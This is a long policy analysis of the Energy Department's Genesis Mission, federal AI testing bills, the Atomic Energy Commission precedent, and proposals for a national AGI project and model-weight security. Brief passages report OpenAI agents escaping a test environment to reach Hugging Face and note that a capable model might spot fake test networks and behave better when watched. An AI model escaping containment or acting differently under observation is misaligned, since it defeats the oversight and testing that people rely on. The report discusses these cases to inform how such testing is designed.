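*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the order behind the programme, directs the Secretary of Energy to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories in a single platform. Scientists would use it to train models for their own fields and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The Secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 national challenges for the programme and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The order gives the department no role in testing companies' models before release.

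The programme's best-known aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years. It comes from the department's press release on the launch, which McKenzie (2025) quoted, and does not appear in the order. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the programme, applies the aim to all US research spending, which he puts at $1 trillion a year. No agreed measure of research productivity exists, so it will be hard to tell in 2035 whether he has succeeded.

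In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The same month, it announced $320 million for AI development.

In March 2026, the Department of Energy invited research teams to compete for $293 million across 26 challenges, and it received more than 5,000 proposals. By October it had a first-year portfolio of 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Twelve larger awards announced that month totalled $159 million, or about $13 million each. One pays for a digital copy of an experimental fusion machine, so that engineers can test ways of running the real one. Another pays for AI to help design microchips for space and other harsh environments. According to MeriTalk, the government has the right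 to use what the teams invent, but the teams typically own it, even though the funding is public.

### Whose models the laboratories use

The laboratories train their own scientific models but rely mainly on companies for general-purpose AI. The Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026) describes a consortium of laboratories that builds shared tools for the Genesis teams. One tool uses an AI agent to prepare scientific data, and researchers can choose Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex or several others as the agent. Another team ran Llama 3.3, a model that Meta published, on a supercomputer at Argonne.

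Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the company Reflection AI agreed in May 2026 to provide models to the national laboratories. Reflection makes open-weight models, which anyone may download. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's work with AlphaEvolve, a closed Google system that writes and improves code, suggests that closed models can also help with scientific discovery, contrary to a claim made with the Reflection announcement that "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model". Oak Ridge researchers connected AlphaEvolve to the Frontier supercomputer, and some tuning work that could have taken months or years took days, as Oscar Hernandez of Oak Ridge explained in MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. An advantage of open weights is that a laboratory can keep the same version for years and run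 it on its own machines without sending data anywhere.

The department comes closest to making a large general model with Genesis-Science-1, which it announced in July 2026 with Arcee, a small American developer. According to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company has secured the computing, trains the model and prepares it for release, while the department's scientists choose problems, supply data and judge the results. The model will have around a trillion weights, which Arcee promised to publish before the end of 2026. The department says people will have to approve decisions on safety, publication and the use of resources, and the model will have no blanket access to the department's systems.

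Whether Genesis-Science-1 counts as a frontier model depends on the definition. The Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 would have included any model with more than a trillion weights, and Genesis-Science-1 is about that size. S. 2938 sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, which the model probably falls short of. Arcee's previous large model is sparse, meaning only some of its weights work on any one token. If the new one is also sparse and Arcee trains it on 20 trillion tokens, it would need more than 800 billion weights active on each token to reach the threshold, and a sparse model of this size would use far fewer.

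### Computing to train and computing to test

Two bills from before the Genesis Mission would have expanded the department's AI work. The TEST AI Act of 2023 would have had NIST and the department jointly build AI testbeds, some of them classified. A summary from Senator Luján's office, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, called the department the only agency with the computing and data "necessary to build and test advanced AI systems". The 2024 bill would have given the department three years to develop "best-in-class" models for open science and national security.

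The claim about building was defensible in 2023. Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer has about 37,600 processors, each capable of up to 3.8×10^14 operations a second of the kind used in AI training. If engineers could have kept it running at a third of its top speed, it would have taken about seven weeks to do the 2×10^25 operations that Epoch AI estimates were needed to train GPT-4.

Companies have since built much larger machines. The Top500 list of supercomputers gives the electrical power that the department's three best-known machines draw while running a standard test. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026. The figure below for Solstice, which the department announced with Nvidia and Oracle in October 2025, is a rough estimate based on 1.8 kilowatts for each of the 100,000 planned processors.

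| Machine | Site | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | about 25 MW |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | about 30 MW |
| Aurora | Argonne | about 39 MW |
| Solstice (planned) | Argonne | about 180 MW |
| Colossus 2 | xAI, Memphis area | about 946 MW |

Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora together draw about 10% as much power as Colossus 2, and Solstice would bring that to about 30%. The comparison is loose because the Colossus 2 figure is the capacity of a whole site, but the gap is too large for more careful measurement to close.

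On the same assumptions as before, El Capitan would need about eleven weeks to train a model at the Senate bill's threshold, and about a year to match Epoch's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 3. A site the size of Colossus 2 could reach the threshold in three or four days. The NNSA already uses El Capitan to simulate nuclear weapons, so the department could train a model that the bill covers only if it gave up a great deal of other work, and it could not keep pace with the leading companies.

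Testing a model takes far less computing than training it. Running a finished model takes about two operations for each weight and token, compared with six in training. If testers had the model from the earlier example, trained on 40 trillion tokens, read and write 1.4 billion tokens, they would use about 1/86,000 of its training compute. That would be enough for 100,000 test conversations of 14,000 tokens each. The ModCon team processed 1.4 billion tokens with Llama 3.3 in 35 minutes, on about a fifth of Aurora. Frontier models are often larger than Llama 3.3, and tests in which agents work for days use many more tokens, but even 100 billion tokens would take less than a thousandth of the example model's training compute.

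Comparisons with Colossus 2 therefore weaken the case for having the department build frontier models, but hardly affect the case for having it test them. The NNSA tested Claude for nuclear risks in a secure cloud, so it didn't need a laboratory supercomputer.

### Money and pay

The department's budget for this work is small and uncertain. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 fiscal year, and both chambers refused. FedScoop reported that in November 2026 a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil told the outlet that the programme was "limited by funding". Other scientists complain that his office is taking money from their research to pay for it. Gil disputed such reports in an interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

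By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to a count published by Tom's Hardware. At that rate they would spend $467.8 million in less than six hours. Much of their money pays for data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers, and the Senate figure probably leaves out much of the cost of the department's supercomputers, but the department would still spend far less after adjusting for both.

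Good testers may be harder to get than money for machines. Most federal civil servants can earn no more than just under $200,000 in salary. Scientists at the contractor-run laboratories are not on that pay scale and may earn more, but the laboratories have no shares to give them. OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported. The 2024 bill called for the department to hire and train at least 500 researchers. Matching OpenAI's share-based pay alone for 500 people would cost about $750 million a year, nearly a third of the $2.4 billion the bill would have authorised.

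The department wouldn't have to match industry pay for everyone, because some people will take less money for public service, a secure job or work they can't do elsewhere. The weapons laboratories have always recruited on those terms. That has worked best in subjects such as warhead design, where the government is the only employer, whereas a specialist in deceptive AI can choose between several rich companies.

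### Whether the expertise reaches beyond nuclear weapons

The department's cleared staff, guarded sites and weapons experts give it a clear advantage in tests that involve secrets. Critics answer that many of the dangers the Senate bill covers are unrelated to nuclear weapons.

The criticism goes too far on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, which the department's adversarial tests already cover in part. The ModCon consortium is building AI agents that look for weaknesses in a model and then exploit or repair them. When it asked research teams about their needs, five named adversarial testing as a priority. But the consortium wants to make the department's scientific models safe to use, and its presentation names only eight people on the safety team. The team would need to be much larger and have different skills to judge whether a frontier model could break into a company's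 network.

The criticism is strongest on deception and loss of control. The Department of Energy's public account of its AI security work covers adversarial tests, testbeds, privacy technology and assessments of what models can do in science. It includes nothing specific about models that deceive their operators or escape control. S. 2938 would add both problems to the department's work without funding new staff.

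Supporters can reply that the department would not have to do all the testing itself. S. 2938 calls for independent outside assessors where feasible, and the department's laboratories could have a group such as METR test for deception while their own staff tested for weapons risks. This would work, but the department would then be contributing its secure sites and legal powers more than its knowledge, and Congress could give those powers to another agency.

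The secure sites could still be useful for testing loss of control, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test that was supposed to contain them. The weapons laboratories have kept classified computers off the public internet for decades, so it would be much harder for an agent that escaped its test environment there to reach anyone else's systems. But testers would have to build imitation websites and networks for it to attack, and a capable model might detect that they were fake and behave better than it would outside.

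Secrecy also makes hiring harder. The security clearance for nuclear weapons data is generally open only to American citizens, and getting one can take many months. Many leading AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and some of them could not work on the classified tests that S. 2938 requires. The department could do more of the work in the open, since most evidence about whether a model lies to its users contains no weapons secrets. However, the bill makes classified testing the standard for every kind of risk.

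## The Atomic Energy Commission as a precedent

The Department of Energy has its weapons secrets and most of its laboratories because Congress nationalised atomic energy in 1946. The government's monopoly lasted almost intact for eight years. Congress then let private companies in by stages, and in 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the same officials promoted nuclear power and judged its safety. These later years are more relevant to plans for federal AI testing than the early period that advocates of a new Manhattan Project for AI invoke.

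### The monopoly of 1946

President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) on 1 August 1946. At the start of 1947, a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the bomb project from the Army. Under the act, the president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The armed forces kept some influence. An officer ran the commission's military division, and a committee from the War and Navy Departments could object to its decisions. If either department's secretary agreed with an objection, he could take it to the president, whose decision was final. The president also had to approve the production of bombs at least once a year and could order the commission to hand them over to the armed forces. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act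 of 1946*, the military had custody of nearly every American nuclear weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward, though it could not use them without presidential authority. The president could therefore end civilian custody without a new law.

The Atomic Energy Commission owned every plant that made fissile material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. It also owned the material, whoever had made it. If a university lawfully produced a few grams of plutonium in a privately funded experiment, the commission took ownership and had to pay compensation, though it might let the university keep the plutonium in its laboratory. The commission could supply researchers and hospitals with fissile material, but never enough for a weapon, and it had to take the material back from anyone who ignored its safety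 standards.

Congress let companies mine uranium, although they needed a licence to sell the ore, and let contractors operate the commission's plants. But the Act revoked patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, with compensation, and required inventors to report new discoveries of this kind. It gave the government custody, operation and ownership together, which no current AI bill proposes.

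### Restricted Data

The 1946 Act also created a category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or generating power from it, except what the commission had decided was safe to publish.

Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because, unlike most government secrets, it is secret even if no official decides to classify it. This rule meant Anthropic could not safely write its own answer key for the tests of Claude on nuclear topics.

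Prosecutors could convict someone for disclosing the secret data only if they proved that the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or at least had reason to expect such a result. The heaviest penalty, death, required both an intent to injure the country and a recommendation from the jury.

Courts have never settled how far this rule can restrain private citizens. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The author had pieced the article together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

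### What Klaus Fuchs gave away

Government control did not keep the bomb's design secret. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team on the Manhattan Project. The Americans had accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Fuchs confessed a few months later, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

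Fuchs passed on the design before the 1946 Act existed, so his case is weak evidence about the FBI checks the Act later required, though it is better evidence about government custody in general. The Army had fenced and guarded Los Alamos and censored its mail, yet a trusted scientist could still leak what he knew. A private company might have done no better, but anyone who proposes moving model weights to a guarded federal site still has to account for the risk of leaks by the engineers who would work on them there.

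A thief would also gain more from AI weights than the Soviet Union gained from Fuchs. Fuchs supplied a bomb design, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium, and historians often estimate that he saved them a year or two. Someone who copied a model's weights would have the finished product. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

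### Private reactors, then private fuel

Congress ended the monopoly on civilian uses in 1954, mainly because it feared falling behind other countries. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, found that forecasts of electricity demand had suggested no immediate need for nuclear plants. But Britain was making progress with nuclear power, and the Soviet Union might overtake the United States. American companies also told Congress in 1953 that they could not develop nuclear power while the law kept the necessary data from them, a restriction Congress had imposed to protect the American lead.

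The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and run reactors if the commission licensed them. It also gave them access to much more of the technical data, but the government kept ownership of the fuel and lent it to them. The commission first issued a construction permit, and once the plant was complete and met the safety requirements, it gave the owner a licence to load fuel and operate. The Act also provided for hearings, judicial review and the revocation of licences (U.S. Congress, 1954).

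The companies were slower to respond than Congress had hoped, because reactors were expensive and an accident could ruin their owners. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor. In 1957 General Electric warned that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more cover. Congress added $500 million of federal cover that year, so the government took on part of the owners' risk even though it had given up ownership.

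In August 1964, U.S. Congress' *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) then allowed private ownership of the fuel. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) called it the most significant amendment to the atomic energy laws since 1954. The government kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons throughout.

### The reactor near Detroit

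The 1954 Act required the commission to continue making weapons, encourage a commercial nuclear industry, and protect the public from that industry's hazards. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", a common view inside the agency.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor was a fast breeder, which is designed to produce more fuel than it uses, and engineers had much less experience with this type than with ordinary reactors. The application was the first under the commission's own programme to support demonstration plants. The commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded in an internal report that there was too little information to be sure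 the reactor could operate there "without public hazard".

The dispute became public by accident. In June the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was defending its budget before Congress when he mentioned, to show that industry was making progress, that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. The commission had not yet decided on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the experts' doubts. The congressional committee that oversaw the commission asked for the report, but refused the commission's condition that it be kept confidential. The commission also turned down a request from Michigan's governor.

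On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit three to one, with Murray against. Their staff had recommended approval because the company had promised tests to answer the experts' questions. The commissioners added the word "conditional" to the permit, meaning the company had to settle those questions before it could operate the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

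(Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) writes that Strauss attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review. By Walker and Wellock's dates, the vote came six days before the ceremony. The impropriety lay in his promise to attend while the question was open.)

In the commission's defence, a construction permit did not allow the plant to operate, and the Supreme Court upheld this approach in 1961. Part of the reactor's core did melt in 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, but the accident harmed nobody outside the plant. The experts of 1956 had not predicted it; they had reported that too little was known. The case against the commission is that it kept this advice from Congress and a state governor while its chairman had a public stake in the project.

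Walker and Wellock explain the decision without accusing anyone of indifference to safety. Safety was a matter of judgement, and officials found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the remaining problems than to assume that companies would build reactors. An official under pressure to show results can make this mistake in good faith.

### Why Congress broke up the commission

After the dispute, the congressional committee's staff considered whether one agency should promote nuclear power and another regulate it. They advised against the split, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. In 1957 Congress chose smaller reforms, giving the advisory committee a basis in law, making its reports on licence applications public and requiring a hearing on every reactor. The commission opposed all three measures but accepted them because they were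 attached to the insurance bill it wanted.

The conflict remained after these reforms. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the commission's Idaho site tested emergency cooling on a simulated reactor core nine inches long. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. If the same thing happened in a power station, the core could melt.

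The model differed from a real reactor in size and design, so the tests did not show that existing plants would fail. But the commission tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, it was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder programme, and utilities were pressing it to license plants faster. It had also moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to breeder development, despite complaints from its safety staff. The 1957 law had made the advisers' reports on licences public, but the commission still controlled its test results and research budget.

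By the early 1970s one critic was comparing the dual role to "letting the fox guard the henhouse". But the break-up was only partly about safety. During the energy crisis of 1973–74, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that would concentrate on licensing reactors and presumably do it faster. According to a committee report by the U.S. Senate (1974), the bill was meant to bring scattered energy research together and to improve the regulation of nuclear power.

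President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two agencies replaced the Atomic Energy Commission on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories, research and weapons work, and became part of the new Department of Energy on 1 October 1977. The department therefore descends from the side of the old commission that built weapons and promoted nuclear power. Its chief historian said that the legacy of nuclear weapons, including the clean-up of old sites, had recently accounted for more than two-thirds of the department's budget (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025).

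The NRC (2014) credits the separation with making oversight of the industry credible, though the agency was created by that separation and so is not a neutral judge of it. Separation did not guarantee safety. In 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after operators failed to recognise that the reactor was losing coolant.

Others think the split was a mistake. Devanney's *conflict of interest yes please* argues that the old commission's dual role gave the country some of the cheapest electricity ever generated, from plants that harmed no member of the public. The electricity was cheap partly because General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars selling early plants at fixed prices. But Devanney has a point that a regulator responsible only for safety is blamed for accidents and gets no credit for cheap power, so it may be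 too cautious. Complaints about the NRC have persisted, and Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, trace five decades of attempts to reform it, up to an executive order by President Trump.

### Testing AI while promoting it

S. 2938 would put the department in a position like the old commission's, because the department would test models made by its own partners in the Genesis Mission. If the testers found a serious danger in a partner's model, their report could embarrass the programme, much as the experts' report on Lagoona Beach embarrassed the supporters of demonstration reactors. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test, so the department might also be tempted to ask a partner's competitor for more information than necessary.

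The Department of Energy would have less power than the Atomic Energy Commission had, because it could not refuse a licence. But outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a report had been softened, because the tests would be classified. In 1956 Congress learned of the experts' doubts only because a commissioner mentioned them in a hearing.

Supporters of the department can reply that a separate office within it could be independent. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate transmission of electricity and gas, is a good precedent. Congress created the department in 1977 with the commission inside it, but the Secretary of Energy can't overrule the commission's decisions. An AI testing office set up the same way could draw on the laboratories' experts and secure sites without answering to the people who run Genesis. The staffing argument of the 1950s also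 applies, since few people can test frontier models and two agencies would compete to hire them.

The reply is sound only if the office controls its own findings and budget. The old commission had a regulatory staff from the mid-1950s, and by 1971 a Director of Regulation led it. Walker and Wellock credit this staff with strict requirements that the industry disliked. But the commissioners, who also wanted the industry to grow, had the final say. An independent AI office would need the right to send its results to Congress without the Secretary's approval, and money that the Secretary could not move to Genesis. S. 2938 includes neither protection and gives the whole programme to the Secretary, though Congress could amend the bill.

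Making a regulator a separate office or agency does not protect it from a president. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Hanson said he was given no cause.

### How far AI resembles atomic energy

The 1946 controls worked best on fissile material, which is hard to make and can be counted. Producing it took enormous plants, and any theft reduced the owner's stock. The commission could also give a hospital an amount that was useful but too small for a bomb. None of this applies to model weights. Copying them leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and a small fraction of a model is useless to a lawful borrower.

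Weights are more like the bomb's design, which stopped being a US monopoly when Fuchs passed it to the Soviet Union. AI chips are a better counterpart to fissile material. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could count the chips in a data centre. S. 2938 requires a plan for permanent oversight, which would cover this kind of monitoring. But companies also use these chips for weather forecasting and drug research, so owning many of them is much weaker evidence of frontier AI development than owning a few kilograms of plutonium is of a weapons programme.

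The two technologies also began under different owners. The bomb was a state project, so the 1946 Act mostly moved property between parts of the government, and its promises of compensation applied to only a few private holdings. Private companies built frontier AI, and a government that wanted to own it would have to buy some of the most valuable businesses in the country. It would also have to persuade their engineers to stay, whereas most of the bomb project's scientists already worked for the government or its contractors. Secrecy would also be harder to impose. The Army guarded its methods from the beginning, but AI researchers have published many of theirs, and developers in several countries use them.

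When Congress banned private atomic business in 1946, the public lost little because hardly any existed. Atomic bombs had no civilian buyers, and nobody had yet built a nuclear power station. Congress wrote in the Act that it could not yet determine how civilian use of atomic energy would affect society. AI already has over a billion users, so an eight-year ban on private suppliers would take away a service that people and businesses depend on.

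A civilian reactor resembles frontier AI more closely than a bomb does. It has a private owner and paying customers, and it can harm people who never agreed to the risk. The regulators of the 1950s also had to decide with little evidence, as AI evaluators do now. The chairman of the advisory committee told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". A similar two-step licence for AI would require permission before a large training run and again before release. S. 2938 sets a condition only before release, and developers can meet it by cooperating.

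The Atomic Energy Commission's licensing system fell behind even though reactors take years to build. Between 1965 and 1970, the commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so if reviews took that long, a developer would often have a successor ready before it had permission to release the original model.

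## Proposals for a single government project to build advanced AI

A single national AI project would give the government some of the control over AI that Congress gave it over atomic energy in 1946, although private companies built the AI industry. Its supporters want the government to take custody of the most advanced models and direct how companies build them, which goes well beyond the testing in S. 2938.

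Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). His chapter *IV. The Project* is mainly a forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will run some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He also thinks the government should do this, although he would almost never support its heavy involvement in other technologies.

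### The case for government custody

The argument starts with military power. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence, which could invent weapons, hack far better than any person and perhaps guide drones that destroy a country's nuclear forces before it can use them. He thinks a lead of a few months might then decide a war, and that the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

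He then argues that companies cannot keep such a weapon from spies, who can copy the weights. If China's Ministry of State Security made stealing them its top priority, a private company probably could not stop it. Protecting the weights would require strict vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for secret material, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and guards around the data centres. He thinks this alone would justify a government project.

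He also worries about private control of superintelligence. A chief executive who controlled it would have something like a personal nuclear arsenal, and companies' internal checks have a poor record. OpenAI's nonprofit board, for example, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to reinstate him within days. The checks on government are courts, a constitution and generals who may refuse illegal orders, and they have lasted for more than two centuries.

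His last reason is safety. Competing companies may all press ahead despite warning signs, whereas a single project with a secure lead could give up some of that lead to be more cautious. He imagines its leaders deciding, from ambiguous test results, whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. He compares such decisions to fighting a war and argues that ordinary regulation would be too slow for them. He admits that a government project might also handle them badly.

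The parts of the argument depend on each other. The US would have no lead to use for safety work if spies could steal the model weights, and officials would have much less reason to take over the AI industry if superintelligence turned out not to decide wars.

Aschenbrenner expected a looser arrangement than the atomic monopoly, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. It might be a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud companies that own most of the computers. The laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and he compared the merger to the safety commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the Senate might confirm the people in charge.

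Under this plan, the government would operate the models jointly with the companies and would control access to them. The companies could keep their shareholders and return to civilian business once the most dangerous period had passed. Boeing did something similar when it built bombers for the Air Force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress on the rivalry with China, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI.

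Its annual report recommended that Congress give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the Secretary of Defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. A manufacturer with orders for electrical transformers from a shopping centre and a DX-rated data centre would have to supply the data centre first.

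The commission requested less than the name suggests. The companies would have worked under contract and kept their model weights, and neither of the two requests would have merged them. The plan was meant to speed up AI development and contained little about who would hold the technology.

### The forecasts so far

By December 2026 Congress had not created the commission's programme, and the leading laboratories remained separate competitors. The Genesis Mission applies AI to science and relies heavily on companies' models, so it is not a substitute. The government has instead increased its control over individual developers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites an early government preview of new models and an export control directive, which fit soft nationalisation better than a merger of the laboratories.

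Aschenbrenner's date has not passed yet, and several of his intermediate forecasts look reasonable. He expected AI to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year in revenue by 2025 or 2026, and Anthropic's revenue alone was running at well over half that rate by July 2026. But he expected Congress to pay for the computers. The large technology companies are paying for them instead, so a shortage of money is now a weak reason for a national project.

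Critics questioned the forecast of AGI by 2027 from the beginning. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that it rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner* applies securitisation theory, which studies how people turn an issue into a security threat to justify extraordinary measures. On this account, a story about national survival makes a race look unavoidable and leads readers to neglect a pause or cooperation with China. This criticism explains why the argument persuades people but can't show whether the threat is real.

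Events in 2026 support a weaker version of the military premise. OpenAI's agents showed that AI can already carry out serious cyberattacks when they broke into Hugging Face. *After Mythos*, a security plan from the think tank IAPS, assumes that America's adversaries will soon have similar abilities. But these abilities fall far short of a lead that would decide a war. To win outright, the leading country would have to disable its rival's nuclear weapons, and no AI system has come close to demonstrating that it could do this.

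### What it takes to stop a state

The security premise is easier to examine, because RAND (2024), a research organisation with long experience of defence work, has set out what protecting model weights would involve. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It identified 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop.

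| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a measure | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on laptops | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how much data can leave | 4 |
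| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection | 8 |

The last two rows can describe the same intelligence service, but they differ in how much priority it gives an operation. At SL4, a laboratory should withstand the kind of operation that a leading service can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the few operations that a major power puts ahead of everything else. Aschenbrenner assumes that the weights of a superintelligence would be China's first target, so his argument implies that SL5 is needed.

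In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security agencies. A central difficulty is that companies sell access to their models over the internet, so the copies that serve customers have to send out answers. RAND proposed keeping all other copies on an isolated network, under rules that stop even authorised staff from carrying much data out of the room.

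A limit on outgoing data gives less protection against model theft when it must also allow heavy customer traffic. If the hardware lets out only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who has got inside needs almost eight months to send out the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model. If customers receive a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, a limit high enough for that traffic would let the thief send the file in half a day. Engineers can set separate limits on each machine and look for unusual traffic, but the experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits would work without harming the service.

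They disagreed even more about the highest levels. Some thought that SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. One group wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, and another considered that unnecessary or impractical. The levels therefore reflect informed opinion, and a laboratory that met every SL5 requirement still could not be sure it was safe.

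Protecting ideas would restrict staff more than protecting files. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the security levels to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. A researcher can explain some of these techniques in a half-hour call, so securing the servers is not enough. At the highest level, researchers with access to the most sensitive techniques would need security clearances or similar vetting. They could not work from home, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups, although AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

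Some of the buildings and clearances would take years to prepare. No frontier laboratory has worked under the full set of rules, so any estimate of the loss of speed is a guess. The experts often disagreed about whether the protection would be worth it.

### Security without a merger

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up a national project, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. If so, the companies urgently need help, but this doesn't require a single project, because the government could help several companies at once.

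Much of the work since 2024 takes this approach. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that aimed to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) added a design for buildings that run finished models, with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. The standard and the design are progress towards an SL5 data centre, but neither is a working one.

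Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach that level of security. The plan, published on the website of the think tank IFP, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) help check important software for weaknesses. IAPS would have the NSA offer developers and data centres voluntary help in detecting intruders. Congress could also make good security compulsory. A RAND study looked at the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, where companies remain separate but public agencies and industry bodies enforce common standards, because the market alone did not produce enough security.

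A good argument for a single project is that it would give thieves fewer places to steal model weights, and they need only one copy. If five laboratories each had a 10% chance of losing their weights in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would lose them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A merged project with the same 10% risk would be much safer. But it would also be a more valuable target, and if greater Chinese efforts raised its risk above 41%, the merger would have made theft more likely. The government might also have too few security-cleared specialists to protect five laboratories properly, which would be another reason to have fewer laboratories.

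Advanced AI could also be stolen from the government. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, and the Army's guards at Los Alamos did not stop Klaus Fuchs from passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Evidence since 2024 has strengthened the claim that companies can't stop a determined state on their own. That claim is now a weaker argument for a single project, however, because the same experts have begun to design protection that separate companies could use.

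The timing still supports Aschenbrenner's argument. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, laboratories on their present course will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. If he is right about what follows automation, SL5 would come too late to prevent theft.

### Sabotage by rivals

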